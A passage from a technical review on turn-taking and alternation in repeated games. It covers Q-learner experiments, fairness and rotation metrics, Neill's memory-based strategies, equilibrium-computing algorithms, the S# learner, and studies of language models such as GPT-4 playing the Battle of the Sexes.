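| | Ballistic, low stakes | Ballistic, high stakes | Dynamic, low stakes | Dynamic, high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
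| Fairness | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Surprisal | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

Efficiency is the share of the available money that a pair earned. Fairness is the number of times the less successful player got the better target, divided by the number of times the other player got it. Surprisal measures how hard it is to predict the next outcome from earlier ones, so a low value means a regular pattern.

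People avoided ties much more often than independent randomizing would predict, even in the ballistic version. By Lau and Mui's formula for a single round, players who randomize would avoid a tie in 44% of rounds at low stakes and 32% at high stakes, but the actual pairs did so in about 70%.

Ties fell further when players could watch each other, because one of them could turn away in time. At high stakes, players held out longer in the early rounds but gave way sooner once they had settled on a pattern. At low stakes, many pairs kept resolving each round as it came, which was as efficient and fair as following a pattern but less regular.

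Players could also share the better target fairly without alternating. The program randomly placed it at the top or bottom of the screen in each round, so if one player always went up and the other always went down, each would get it about half the time without having to remember anything. Pairs in the ballistic version settled on this pattern more often than pairs in the dynamic version. An even split of the better target therefore doesn't prove that two players alternated.

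### Q-learners and the discount factor

Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2020), in *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners*, trained pairs of Q-learners on the same game. In the ballistic version, each learner makes one choice per round, and its state consists only of its previous outcome (high reward, low reward or a tie). The discount factor δ in the update therefore links one round to the next, as in the theory of repeated games.

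Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla report that these learners could always achieve turn-taking if δ was above 0.995, the learning rate was below 0.5 and training lasted more than 100,000 rounds. They say people need around 25 rounds.

This is the most direct test of δ for learners in this game, but the evidence is thin. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla credit the result to a student's unfinished thesis and call their own exploration of δ and training length inconclusive. All the runs they plot use δ = 0.9.

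The result is also stricter than equilibrium theory suggests, since alternation is an equilibrium of this game at any discount factor δ. The difficulty is that it is also an equilibrium for one player to always get the good turn.

Greater patience removes some of these one-sided equilibria. In a strict equilibrium, the two learners must make different choices after each of the three possible outcomes (A won, B won or a tie), which leaves eight pairs of strategies. Two alternate, and the other six give one player every good turn. If the good turn is worth 4 and the bad turn 1, all eight are equilibria when δ is below 1/4. Above 1/3, only four remain, including the two that alternate. The other four fail because a patient player can insist on the good turn, accept a tie, and then get a good turn that makes up for the tie.

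However, the same four pairs remain at δ = 0.9 and at δ = 0.995. If learners do need a δ above 0.995, the reason must be how they learn, since the available equilibria are the same.

When Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla raised the discount factor δ to 0.99, turn-taking disappeared among the learners in the dynamic version, whereas people took turns more often in that version. This doesn't show that patience eliminates turn-taking.

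First, δ now discounts each step rather than each round, because the learners also observe both players' vertical positions and choose a new action at every step. If a round lasts ten steps, a δ of 0.99 per step is only about 0.90 per round. Matching 0.995 per round would require about 0.9995 per step.

Second, a higher δ gives learners less reason to stop stalling, because a delayed reward keeps more of its value. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla found that learners postponed the decision by switching direction endlessly, so the researchers had to cap the length of a round and give a reward of 0 when time ran out. They say they are unsure how the zero reward affected the results.

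### Loss aversion

Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla were more interested in whether a small change to the rewards could make turn-taking appear sooner. They replaced each learner's reward r with

U = r − α·max(0, other's recent total − own recent total) − β·max(0, own recent total − other's recent total),

where a recent total is the sum of a player's last two rewards. The α term penalizes a learner for being behind, and the β term penalizes it for being ahead. They use "loss aversion" for α larger than β, and in the purest case β is 0.

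The two-round window matters because it leaves alternating players unaffected. Suppose again that the good turn is worth 4 and the bad turn 1, with α = 0.5 and β = 0. Two players who alternate each have a recent total of 5, so neither is penalized. If one player always gets the good turn, the totals are 8 and 2. The player who is behind then has an effective reward of 1 − 0.5·6 = −2, which is worse than the 0 it would get from tying forever, so it no longer has a reason to give way permanently.

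Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla note that using the last two rounds was important for their results. With a one-round window, a player would incur a penalty on every bad turn, even when it was about to get the good one.

Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla trained 100 pairs for each setting, for 10,000 rounds at δ = 0.9. Raising α from 0 to 0.5 brought fairness close to 1 in both versions of the game, and for many combinations of α and β, turn-taking was the only outcome. Some pairs tied forever, and they suspect too little training may be the cause. The penalty could also explain these ties, since it makes permanent ties better than permanent defeat.

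They identified turn-taking by this fairness score, which counts good turns but ignores their order. This matters less here than it did with people. Once two learners stop exploring and settle on fixed choices, the last outcome determines the next one. They can then win equally often only by alternating, either directly or with a tie in every cycle, or by tying forever.

Other learners take turns even with a low discount factor. In *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions*, Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2020) built agents with two layers. One layer learns from the outcome of the previous round, and the other consists of fixed reflexes that steer the agent towards rewards and away from the other agent. Freire and colleagues used δ = 0.40, an effective horizon of under two rounds, because it helped the model match human data.

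Some of these pairs settled into turn-taking within 50 rounds, and others into one-sided dominance. With the reflexes, pairs earned 86% to 88% of the available reward in the dynamic version, about as much as people. Without the reflexes, pairs earned about 45%, less than the 50% they would get by choosing targets at random. The agents were much less regular than people, with a surprisal of 1.09 to 1.18. A high δ is therefore not necessary for turn-taking in this game, though these learners produced it only some of the time.

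### Measuring turn-taking

Suppose two agents, A and B, compete for a resource eight times, and each wins four times. The order of winners could be ABABABAB, ABBAABBA or AAAABBBB. Every measure based on totals gives these sequences the same score, although the agents alternate only in the first.

*Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) defines perfect alternation as a pattern in which each of n agents is the sole winner exactly once in every n consecutive episodes, where an episode is one contest for the resource. For three agents, ABCABC qualifies, and so does repeating any other fixed order of the three.

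Their main detailed metric, CALT, scores every such window and averages the results. A window's score is (f/a)², where f is the number of different agents that reach the resource during the window and a is the total number of arrivals. A second factor lowers the score when agents arrive together. It is 1 if exactly one agent arrives in each episode and 0 if all agents arrive in every episode.

With two agents, ABBAABBA has seven windows: AB, BB, BA, AA, AB, BB and BA. Four contain both agents and score 1. The other three contain one agent twice and score (1/2)², or 0.25. The average is 4.75/7, or 0.68.

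Papadopoulos and colleagues also propose a faster metric, Rotational Periodicity, which averages two parts:

- Frequency compares the number of times an agent wins alone with its fair share of the episodes.
- Rhythm compares the agent's average wait between wins with the ideal wait of n − 1 episodes, by dividing the smaller by the larger.

In ABBAABBA, each agent wins its fair share of episodes, so frequency is 1. A waits 2, 0 and 2 episodes between its wins, an average of 4/3, which gives a rhythm score of 0.75. B's waits, including those before its first win and after its last, are 1, 0, 2, 0 and 1. They average 0.8, which is also B's rhythm score. The average rhythm score is 0.775, so Rotational Periodicity is 0.89.

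| Winners | Wins, A and B | CALT | Rotational Periodicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABABABAB | 4, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ABBAABBA | 4, 4 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| AAAABBBB | 4, 4 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The last row applies their definitions to a sequence they don't discuss, and it shows a serious problem. A wins four times in a row and then never again, yet Rotational Periodicity is perfect because A's waits of 0, 0, 0 and 4 average exactly 1.

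Papadopoulos and colleagues present the rhythm score as a measure of regularity, but averaging the waits removes nearly all the information about order. An agent's waits always add up to the number of episodes it didn't win alone, and the number of waits differs from the number of wins by at most one. Over a long run, the average wait therefore depends almost entirely on how often the agent wins. If the ABBA pattern continued for 1,000 episodes, its Rotational Periodicity would be 0.999, but its CALT only about 0.63.

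Rotational Periodicity can still detect agents that win too rarely or too often. But a high score doesn't show that they are taking turns, and a low score doesn't show that they win in the wrong order.

### Two to ten learners in the Honey-Jar Game

Papadopoulos and colleagues applied these metrics to Q-learners in the Honey-Jar Game. Each agent starts an episode two steps away from a jar of honey and decides at every step whether to move or stay. The episode ends when at least one agent reaches the jar. A sole winner gets 100. If several but not all agents arrive together, each of them gets 100/n in one version and 100/n² in another. If all arrive together, they get nothing. An agent that doesn't arrive gets 0.

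All the learners had δ = 0.999 and a learning rate of 0.3. Their exploration rate fell from 0.9 to 0.004 over the first three-quarters of training. Training lasted 1,000 episodes for two agents, 4,721 for three, 31,839 for five, 174,583 for eight and 385,281 for ten. For comparison, Papadopoulos and colleagues ran agents that moved or stayed at random.

The following results are averages of two training runs with learners that observed only the agents' positions and got 100/n for a partial tie. Reward fairness here is the lowest total reward divided by the highest.

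| Agents | Reward fairness, learners | CALT, learners | CALT, random | Rotational Periodicity, learners | Rotational Periodicity, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.490 | 0.315 | 0.486 | 0.606 | 0.755 |
| 3 | 0.921 | 0.134 | 0.359 | 0.195 | 0.633 |
| 5 | 0.963 | 0.059 | 0.243 | 0.085 | 0.456 |
| 8 | 0.993 | 0.025 | 0.147 | 0.028 | 0.261 |
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.016 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 0.187 |

Two learners ended in a monopoly, with the same agent winning every time. The scores look less extreme because they cover the whole run, including the long period of exploration. They are consistent with one agent winning about 45% of the episodes, the other winning 22% and nobody winning the rest.

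With three or more learners, total rewards were nearly equal in most cases, but both turn-taking scores were far below those of random play. Reward fairness fell to 0.640 for three learners that remembered the last winner, because one of them took part in fewer ties, but their CALT was almost unchanged at 0.142.

Random agents are a harder baseline to beat than one might expect, because they win at different times by accident. Two of them reach the jar together with probability 5/27, so one wins alone in 81% of episodes. Papadopoulos and colleagues derive this probability for every group size in *The Coordination Gap*, and their predictions closely match the simulations. They also found that CALT rose early in training, while the learners were still exploring, and then fell below the level of random agents as exploration faded.

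Most of the gap comes from collisions. Rotational Periodicity depends almost entirely on how often agents win alone, so one can estimate that frequency from the published scores.

| Agents | Episodes with a sole winner, learners (estimate) | Episodes with a sole winner, random play |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 68% |
| 5 | 9% | 48% |
| 8 | 3% | 28% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 19% |

The order of winners could rarely matter, because the learners nearly always arrived together or not at all. Their rewards were similar because most rewards came from ties, which give everyone involved the same amount.

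The payoffs encourage these ties. Suppose one of three agents is about to win alone and another is staying back. The third agent gets 33 by joining the first and 0 by waiting, so waiting is a sacrifice, as it is on the bad turn in a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that is always in a two-way tie also averages 33 per episode, the same as under perfect alternation, so it gains nothing by switching. Using 100/n² instead lowers the tie payment from 33 to 11 and gives agents a reason to prefer alternation. But this reduction hardly changed the scores, so the size of the payment can't be the whole explanation.

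Papadopoulos and colleagues also split the 100 equally among the agents that arrived. With two agents, CALT then fell from 0.315 to 0.230. Repeated-game theory offers a good explanation: a tie under this rule gives each agent 50, the same as the average from alternating, so an agent that yields gives up 50 now to gain 50 later. By the earlier formula, alternation would need a δ of 1, which no discounting agent has.

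### Why high patience led to different results

Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla report turn-taking when the discount factor δ is above 0.995, but the two Honey-Jar learners formed a monopoly at δ = 0.999. The experiments differ in at least four other ways.

| | Battle of the Exes, ballistic | Honey-Jar Game, two agents |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner observes | its own last outcome | current positions, with or without the last winner |
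| Reward for yielding to the other agent | positive | 0 |
| Training | over 100,000 episodes | 1,000 episodes |
| Decisions per episode | one | several |

In the position-only version, two learners with fixed strategies cannot alternate, because every episode starts from the same positions and they move the same way each time, producing the same result. Papadopoulos and colleagues write that agents could represent a rotation policy with either kind of observation. But a learner that sees only positions cannot tell whose turn it is, so it could alternate only if its estimates kept changing between episodes.

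Adding the last winner to the observations removes this obstacle, even for larger groups, because agents in a fixed rotation only need to know who won last. Yet CALT rose only from 0.315 to 0.322 for two learners. With ten learners it rose from 0.016 to 0.048, still less than half the random score, so lack of memory can't be the only problem.

The reward for yielding probably matters more. The two-agent Honey-Jar Game gives 0 for yielding, so it works like the radio link, where the one-round-memory theory rules out alternation as a strict equilibrium at every δ. In the Battle of the Exes, alternation can be a strict equilibrium at any δ. Raising δ would then help learners in the Battle of the Exes but not in the Honey-Jar Game. However, the theory assumes that agents make a single simultaneous choice in each round, so it applies only loosely to a race with several steps.

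Training length could also explain the results for two learners. At δ = 0.999, the effective horizon is 1,000 decisions, which equals the number of episodes in the whole run. Long-run estimates also change slowly when δ is high. Suppose a learner gets the same reward in the same situation in every episode and updates its estimate once each time, with a learning rate of 0.3. After 1,000 episodes at δ = 0.999, the estimate would have moved only about a quarter of the way to its final value. After 100,000 episodes at δ = 0.995, it would have almost reached that value. But the ten-agent groups trained for 385,281 episodes and still scored below random play, so more training may not be enough.

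How the learners treat the end of an episode also matters, but Papadopoulos and colleagues don't specify this. Q-learning programs often assign no future value to a final state. If theirs did, δ would apply only within a single race, and a learner would never get credit for yielding in one race and winning a later one. Even a δ of 0.999 would then give it no reason to alternate. Papadopoulos and colleagues appear to assume that future episodes count, since they attribute the failure partly to learners being unable to connect losing now with winning later.

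None of these studies changes one feature at a time, so they can't show which difference is decisive. A useful experiment would train two Honey-Jar learners for over 100,000 episodes, with a memory of the last winner and with future value carried across episodes. It would do this first with a reward of 0 for yielding and then with a positive reward.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested simple Q-learners with one set of learning parameters, and they don't claim that learning agents in general are worse than chance at taking turns. They chose simple Q-learners because it is easy to inspect what they have learned, and they expect a stronger algorithm to score differently on the metrics. The one alternative they report, a neural-network version of Q-learning with three agents, had a CALT of 0.126, slightly below the 0.134 of the simple learners and far below the 0.359 of random play.

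## Memory and algorithms that sustain turn-taking

Papadopoulos and colleagues let some of their learners remember who had last won the honey alone. That is all a player needs to know when a rotation runs smoothly. Memory matters more when something goes wrong, because the players must work out whose turn it is, whether someone broke the pattern, and how to resume taking turns.

### What a player has to remember

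With two players, one bit of memory each is enough to sustain turn-taking. Each player can use it to record whose turn it is to defect. That player defects, and the other is supposed to cooperate. If the other player does cooperate, it gets the next turn; otherwise, the same player keeps the turn.

A player who refuses its bad turn faces it again in the next round. This is the mild punishment from Lau and Mui's analysis, so in the prisoner's dilemma the rule is a subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever δ is at least (P−S)/(T−P). A player who cooperates on its good turn gains nothing, because it gets R instead of T and still loses the turn. The rule therefore has no upper limit on δ, unlike two alternating tit-for-tat (TFT) players.

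The moves in the last round can't replace the record, because after mutual defection they don't show who refused to yield. The moves in the last two rounds do show this if one player defected alone and then both defected, since the player who defected alone had just had its good turn and should have yielded. Each further round of mutual defection would require a player to look back one more round, whereas the record never needs more than one bit.

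The drawback is that each player keeps its own record of whose turn it is, and the two records can disagree. If one player restarts with the wrong record, they can both believe they hold the turn. Both then defect, each takes this as the other's refusal to yield, and neither record changes. They keep defecting until one of them cooperates, by accident or on purpose, which brings the records back into agreement. Players who work out whose turn it is from recent moves alone avoid this problem because they both see the same moves.

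### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

TFT players don't track whose turn it is, so an accidental departure from alternation has the same lasting effect as the deliberate ones described earlier. Suppose A and B are alternating, and in round 3 A is due to defect (D) and B to cooperate (C). The effect of a mistake depends on who makes it.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
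|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistake (A, B) | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D | D, C |
| B defects by mistake | D, C | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| A cooperates by mistake | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C | C, C |

The players repeat their matching moves until the next mistake, which makes the moves differ again and restarts the alternation. If mistakes are rare and equally likely for either player, the pair spends half its time alternating, a quarter in mutual cooperation and a quarter in mutual defection. With payoffs of 7, 3, 1 and 0, each player averages 2.75 a round, compared with 3.5 for unbroken alternation. Making mistakes rarer doesn't raise this average, because the pair then stays longer in whichever state it has reached.

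### Neill's Turn-Taking Dilemma

Neill, in *Cooperation and Coordination in the Turn-Taking Dilemma*, looked for strategies that cope better with such mistakes. His game is the non-standard kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which alternation pays most. In his example, two companies decide in each period whether to release a new version of a product. Releasing costs 2. A company that releases alone captures a market worth 9. If both release or neither does, each gets a share worth 3. The payoffs T, R, P and S are therefore 7, 3, 1 and 0.

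Neill compares average payoffs in infinitely long games where players make the wrong move with a probability close to zero. He doesn't discount future payoffs, so his results apply to very patient players. With discounting, alternation in this game needs a discount factor δ of at least 1/6. His strategies depend on the last one or two rounds. Two rounds have 16 possible histories, and if the probability of cooperating after each is 0, ½ or 1, there are about 43 million strategies.

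He ranks strategies by "evolutionary dominance", which measures how well one strategy spreads in a population that uses another. Strategy X can invade Y if a few X players among many Y players do better than the Y players. X scores 1 against Y if only X can invade the other, and 0 if only Y can. If each can invade the other, X's score is its share of the resulting stable mixture. If neither can, X needs some minimum share m of the population to take over, and its score is 1 − m.

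For example, take a simple alternator that cooperates after getting the higher payoff, defects after getting the lower one, and tosses a coin when both players made the same move. Against a copy of itself, it averages 3.5. Against a player who always defects, it averages 2/3 and the defector averages 3, while two constant defectors get 1 each. Neither strategy can invade the other, and the alternator takes over only if it starts with more than 40% of the population. Its score is therefore 0.6, the fraction of starting shares from which it takes over.

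The following table gives average scores against the two-round strategies and the average number of points each player loses when a pair using the same strategy recovers from a mistake. The last column gives the average payoff against win-stay lose-shift (WSLS).

| Strategy (Neill's name) | Rounds remembered | Dominance score | Lost after a mistaken cooperation | Lost after a mistaken defection | Payoff against WSLS |
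|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting alternator (EXALT2) | 2 | 0.986 | 0.5 | 27.25 | 4.00 |
| Always exploits unconditional cooperators (CALT2) | 2 | 0.961 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.10 |
| Impatient alternator (IMPALT2) | 2 | 0.961 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.67 |
| Patient alternator (PALT2) | 2 | 0.939 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.67 |
| Best one-round strategy (RALT1a) | 1 | 0.920 | 5.75 | 5.25 | 2.71 |
| Coin-tossing alternator (RALT1) | 1 | 0.892 | 2 | 4 | 2.75 |
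| Always defect | 0 | 0.869 | – | – | 4.00 |

None of the familiar prisoner's dilemma strategies that Neill tested beat constant defection. Tit-for-tat (TFT) scored 0.574 and win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) scored 0.658. The coin-tossing alternator beat constant defection with only one round of memory. This alternator is Lau and Mui's strategy with the probability of insisting fixed at one half. Their formula gives about 0.6 for very patient players in this game.

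Players who remember two rounds instead of one can recover from mistakes without randomizing. After a mistaken defection, both the patient and the impatient alternator have the offender cooperate next, so the pair loses only one round. The two rules differ when a player accidentally cooperates on its turn to defect. The patient alternator lets that player take its turn one round late, while the impatient one, like the one-bit rule, treats the turn as forfeited. Recovery is equally fast whether both players use the patient rule or both use the impatient one, but the impatient rule scores higher because it gains more from players who always cooperate.

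The winner, EXALT2, recovers poorly from a mistaken defection, and two EXALT2 players go through the equivalent of roughly 11 rounds of mutual defection before they alternate again. With mistakes in 1% of moves, Neill's small-noise formula gives each of them about 3.22 a round, compared with 3.47 for two impatient alternators. EXALT2 wins because it exploits strategies that cooperate half the time against a constant defector, such as WSLS. Always defecting against WSLS yields an average of 4 a round, more than the players in any pair can average by taking turns.

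The ranking therefore depends on the opponents. Neill drew them at random from all two-round strategies. Many of these cooperate when they shouldn't, so a strategy that exploits them scores well. In a population of competent alternators, fast recovery would matter more and the impatient alternator would do better than EXALT2. In either population, two rounds of memory are enough to repair a single mistake quickly.

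### Computing an alternating equilibrium

Neill searched for strategies that do well against many others. A designer who controls both players can instead calculate a pair of strategies that work well together. Burkov and Chaib-draa's *Repeated games for multiagent systems* (2013) notes that most multiagent algorithms for repeated games settle on stationary behavior, where a player chooses each action with the same probability regardless of what has happened before. Stationary players can alternate only by chance. The main exception Burkov and Chaib-draa name is the method in Littman and Stone's *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (2005).

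This method takes the payoff table of a two-player game as input. As Burkov and Chaib-draa describe it, the algorithm computes each player's minmax payoff and picks a pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least that much. It then builds a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that each prescribe a move. One cycle of states produces the chosen averages, and two others punish, for a limited number of rounds, whichever player deviates. Littman and Stone prove that the computation takes polynomial time, so it stays manageable as the payoff table grows.

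In Neill's game, the best equal payoffs are 3.5 each, and the shortest cycle that produces them gives each player one good turn. Suppose A has the first good turn and the cycle restarts after a punishment. Without punishment, A could refuse every bad turn and get 7, 1, 7, 1, an average of 4. With one round of mutual defection after each refusal, A would get 7, 1, 1, an average of 3, so A does better by taking its bad turns.

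This comparison uses plain averages, which amounts to assuming that δ is arbitrarily close to 1. At δ = 0.2, A would refuse its bad turn under the same automaton, because one round of punishment makes yielding worthwhile only if δ is at least about 0.21. The one-bit rule would still work, since its threshold is 1/6. A designer who knows δ can therefore choose a punishment that works for less patient players, but the average-payoff criterion gives no reason to look for one.

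Burkov and Chaib-draa developed an algorithm that takes δ as an input, along with the payoff table and a tolerance for error. It looks for all the average payoffs that subgame-perfect equilibria can produce, and for two players works as follows:

1. Draw a square that contains every possible pair of payoffs.
2. Test each square. Keep it if some pair of payoffs inside it equals (1−δ) times a payoff from the current round plus δ times a future payoff from a square that remains, and if neither player could gain by deviating and then getting its worst remaining future payoff. Otherwise discard it.
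3. Once a full pass discards nothing, divide each square into four and test again. Stop when the squares are small enough for the tolerance.
4. Turn squares into the states of an automaton. Each state prescribes moves and the next state, and a player who deviates is sent to the state that is worst for it.

Alternation survives this procedure as two squares that support each other. In Neill's game at δ = 0.5, the player with the good turn first averages 4.67 and the other 2.33. The second player's 2.33 is the average of the 0 it gets now and the 4.67 it expects from the next round on. If it defected, it would get 1 now and could be held to 1 afterwards, so it prefers to wait. At δ = 0.1, waiting would be worth only 0.64, less than the 1 it can always get by defecting, so the algorithm discards both squares once they are small enough.

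Burkov and Chaib-draa prove that the algorithm always finishes and returns finite automata. A player who deviates can gain at most the chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, alternation might therefore survive at δ = 0.165, slightly below the exact threshold of 0.167.

Greater patience makes the calculation harder. In the worst case, the side of each square must be as small as the tolerance times (1−δ)/2, so raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 requires squares with sides a tenth as long. In a Battle of the Sexes test, tightening the tolerance from 0.5 to 0.025 increased the running time from 15 to 1,750 seconds.

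That test also shows why equal payoffs aren't a reliable sign of alternation. When the couple coordinate, one gets 2 and the other gets 1, and an equal split of 1.5 each appeared among the equilibrium payoffs only as δ grew. Alternation is an equilibrium at every δ, but it always gives slightly more to whoever gets 2 first. An exactly equal split becomes possible at δ = 0.5, with one player getting 2 in the first round and the other getting 2 in every later round.

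### A learner that can propose a plan

Both algorithms compute strategies for the two players together. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) introduces S#, a learner designed to play with partners, including people, without prior information about them. It can also exchange messages with them. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they are not binding and do not directly affect payoffs.

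S# starts from a description of the game and computes a set of "experts". These are complete strategies, including several equilibrium strategies and a simple learning algorithm. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Estimate the highest payoff per round that each expert could achieve, and keep the experts that reach its current aspiration level.
2. Among these, keep the ones that fit the partner's last proposal. If none do, ignore the proposal.
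3. Choose one of the remaining experts, follow it for m rounds, and send messages that describe its plan.
4. Move the aspiration level part of the way towards the average payoff from those rounds.

S#'s falling aspiration level can lead it to accept taking turns. In one of the games that Crandall and colleagues used, two players share nine blocks and try to collect valuable sets of three. The fair division within a round gives each player 18. They do better if one gets 40 and the other 10 and they swap roles every round, which gives each an average of 25. A player that starts with an aspiration of 40 will reject alternation. But if it keeps getting 18 a round and moves its aspiration a tenth of the way towards 18 after each step, its aspiration falls below 25 after 11 steps, and alternation becomes acceptable.

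The rule for choosing experts has no discount factor. It values 40 now and 10 later the same as 10 now and 40 later, so S# compares plans as if it were very patient, though its partner may be less so. If the alternative is 18 in every round, a player taking turns gives up 8 in a round where it gets 10 and gains 22 in the next, where it gets 40. This is worthwhile only if δ is at least 0.36.

In three studies, 220 people played 472 games with each other or with S#. The last study used Chicken, a prisoner's dilemma and the Alternator Game. Without messages, people often failed to cooperate with either each other or S#. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation in both cases. This figure covers all three games, so it only partly measures turn-taking. People also earned substantially more in the block game when they could exchange messages, and so did an early version of S# that sent messages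 but didn't respond to them.

Pairs of S# players did better than pairs of people, mainly because they kept cooperating once they had started and usually did what they had announced. Many people broke off successful cooperation, which almost always lowered their own payoff. The students in Hong Kong, by contrast, almost never stopped alternating once they had begun.

S# has no general guarantee of success. It extends S++, an earlier algorithm without messages. Crandall's *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* presents S++ along with a measure of how far a player falls short of the best possible payoff. No algorithm can guarantee to eliminate this shortfall in general.

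S++ can also influence how its partner learns, sometimes with unfair results. When two S++ players play Chicken, each first tries to make the other give way every time, and both switch to fair strategies when this fails. Crandall and colleagues found that S++ taught one reinforcement learner to accept the worse role. S++ itself yields to a partner that never gives way. An algorithm that shapes its partner's learning therefore has an incentive to take turns only if the partner resists being exploited.

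### How much the designer contributes

Of these algorithms, the two that compute equilibria take turns only because their designers chose the equilibrium in advance. If A and B run automata from the same calculation, the initial state determines who goes first, and the punishments match. But the calculation doesn't explain how agents from different designers would arrive at compatible automata.

Neill's strategies can be used to show that when two players alternate by different rules, a mistake can lead to larger losses without permanently ending the alternation. Consider a patient alternator playing an impatient one, a pairing Neill doesn't examine. If the patient player accidentally cooperates on its good turn, it tries to take the turn in the next round, but the impatient player treats the turn as forfeited, so both defect. Working through their rules gives an average loss of about 8 points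 each before they alternate again, compared with 0.5 if both had the same rule. If the impatient player makes the mistake, each waits for the other, and the average loss is about 3.7 points. The players resume alternating in both cases because their rules include some randomization.

The objection is weaker for S#, since it had to cooperate with people who didn't share its program. But its designers still supplied the equilibrium strategies and the list of possible messages. Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms, which helps separate the effect of the strategies from the effect of learning. They ranked the algorithms on six measures in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. The ranks below are averages across all types of two-player, two-action games, where 1 is best. EEE and Exp3 are older rules for choosing among experts.

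| Rule for choosing an expert | Full set of experts | Simple set of experts |
|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| EEE | 9.1 | 15.7 |
| Exp3 | 17.2 | 20.9 |

A richer set of strategies improved every rule, so the designers' choices mattered. But S++ did much better than the other two rules with the same full set, and it did better with the simple set than either of them did with the full one. Having a good equilibrium strategy in the set isn't enough if the algorithm doesn't select it or abandons it too soon. Ordinary Q-learning had an average rank of 14.4, ranking between 17th and 20th in the shorter games but 7th on most measures in the longest.

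Every algorithm must make some assumptions about its partner. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that no learning algorithm can reliably cooperate with partners that adapt in arbitrary ways. For example, one partner might alternate forever if the learner insists in the first round and defect forever if it yields, while another does the reverse. The learner can't tell them apart before its first move, so either move risks permanently losing its partner's cooperation. Messages would help only if the partner answered truthfully, which is itself an assumption about the partner.

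## Whether language-model agents take turns

Language models can play repeated games without a special learning rule. The experimenter gives the model a prompt that describes the payoffs and lists the moves so far. The model answers with a move, and a program adds the result to the prompt for the next round. The model's weights don't change, so it can adapt to its partner only by picking up patterns in the prompt, a process called in-context learning.

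Some of the Q-learners' difficulties disappear with language models. A language model can read all ten rounds of a short match at once, including who broke a pattern and when. Both players usually read the same record, so they needn't disagree about whose turn it is, as players with private one-bit records can. Randomness comes from a setting called temperature instead of an exploration rate. At 0 the model gives its most probable answer, and at higher values it sometimes gives a less probable one.

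The discount factor has no obvious counterpart in a language model. In Q-learning, δ is a number in the update rule, but a language model playing one of these games updates nothing and receives no reward, since the payoffs are only words in its prompt. Unless the prompt states a δ, an observer can only infer how patient a player would have to be to make the same choices. Where alternation is an equilibrium at every δ, an observer can't infer this from alternating choices.

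### GPT-4 and an alternating partner

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. These models are several generations old, but the experiment is still one of the clearest on turn-taking. In the Battle of the Sexes, one program alternated between the two options, starting with the one its partner preferred.

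GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option, so the two players coordinated only every other round. With the payoffs of 3 and 2 used earlier, a player who always chooses its preferred option gets 15 over ten rounds, while one who follows the alternating pattern gets 25.

Impatience can't explain this, because the program alternated regardless of what GPT-4 did, and going along with a fixed schedule gives the higher payoff at any δ in this game. Akata and colleagues also changed the order and names of the options and expressed the payoffs in points, dollars or coins, but GPT-4 still didn't alternate. When they gradually shifted the payoffs from favoring one option to favoring the other, GPT-4 switched to the newly preferred option and stayed there.

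They then tested whether GPT-4 could recognize the pattern. It correctly predicted its partner's next move from round 5 onward when asked during the game, and from round 3 onward when shown the same kind of game as one between two other players. GPT-4 could therefore predict the alternation without using the prediction in its own play.

Finally, they asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, and it began alternating in round 6. The original set-up probably contributed to the failure because it asked for a single token (a word or part of a word), leaving no room for written reasoning. Asking for a prediction first put the partner's likely move into the text before GPT-4 chose.

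GPT-4 had a different obstacle to turn-taking in the prisoner's dilemma, because after a partner defected once, it never cooperated again, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. A player like this can't alternate, since alternating in this game requires the players to take turns defecting, and it would stop cooperating after the partner's first defection. When told that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 resumed cooperating in round 3.

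### Matching choices and taking turns

Later experiments cover more models but don't always record the order of moves. In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) present a program for running games between language models in different languages and with different assigned personalities. In February 2025 they tested Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an OpenAI model listed as GPT-4 in their table of models and GPT-4o in their results.

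Buscemi and colleagues use a Battle of the Sexes in which the two players get 10 and 7 if they choose the same option and nothing if they don't. They count a round as coordinated when the players' choices match. Very different patterns of play can get a perfect score on this measure.

| Choices over ten rounds | Coordinated rounds | Total payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both always choose A | 10 | 100 and 70 |
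| Both choose A, then B, then A, and so on | 10 | 85 and 85 |
| Both choose A five times, then B five times | 10 | 85 and 85 |

All four models coordinated more often as the game went on. By the last rounds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly, GPT-4o moderately well and Mistral Large less well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. These results measure how well pairs avoided a mismatch, so a pair in which one player always gave way would score as well as one that took turns.

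Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had the highest variability from round to round, apparently in this same game. A model that coordinates almost perfectly while its choices keep changing could be taking turns. But it is unclear from the formula whether variability measures choices, matches or payoffs, and occasional failures to coordinate would also increase variability.
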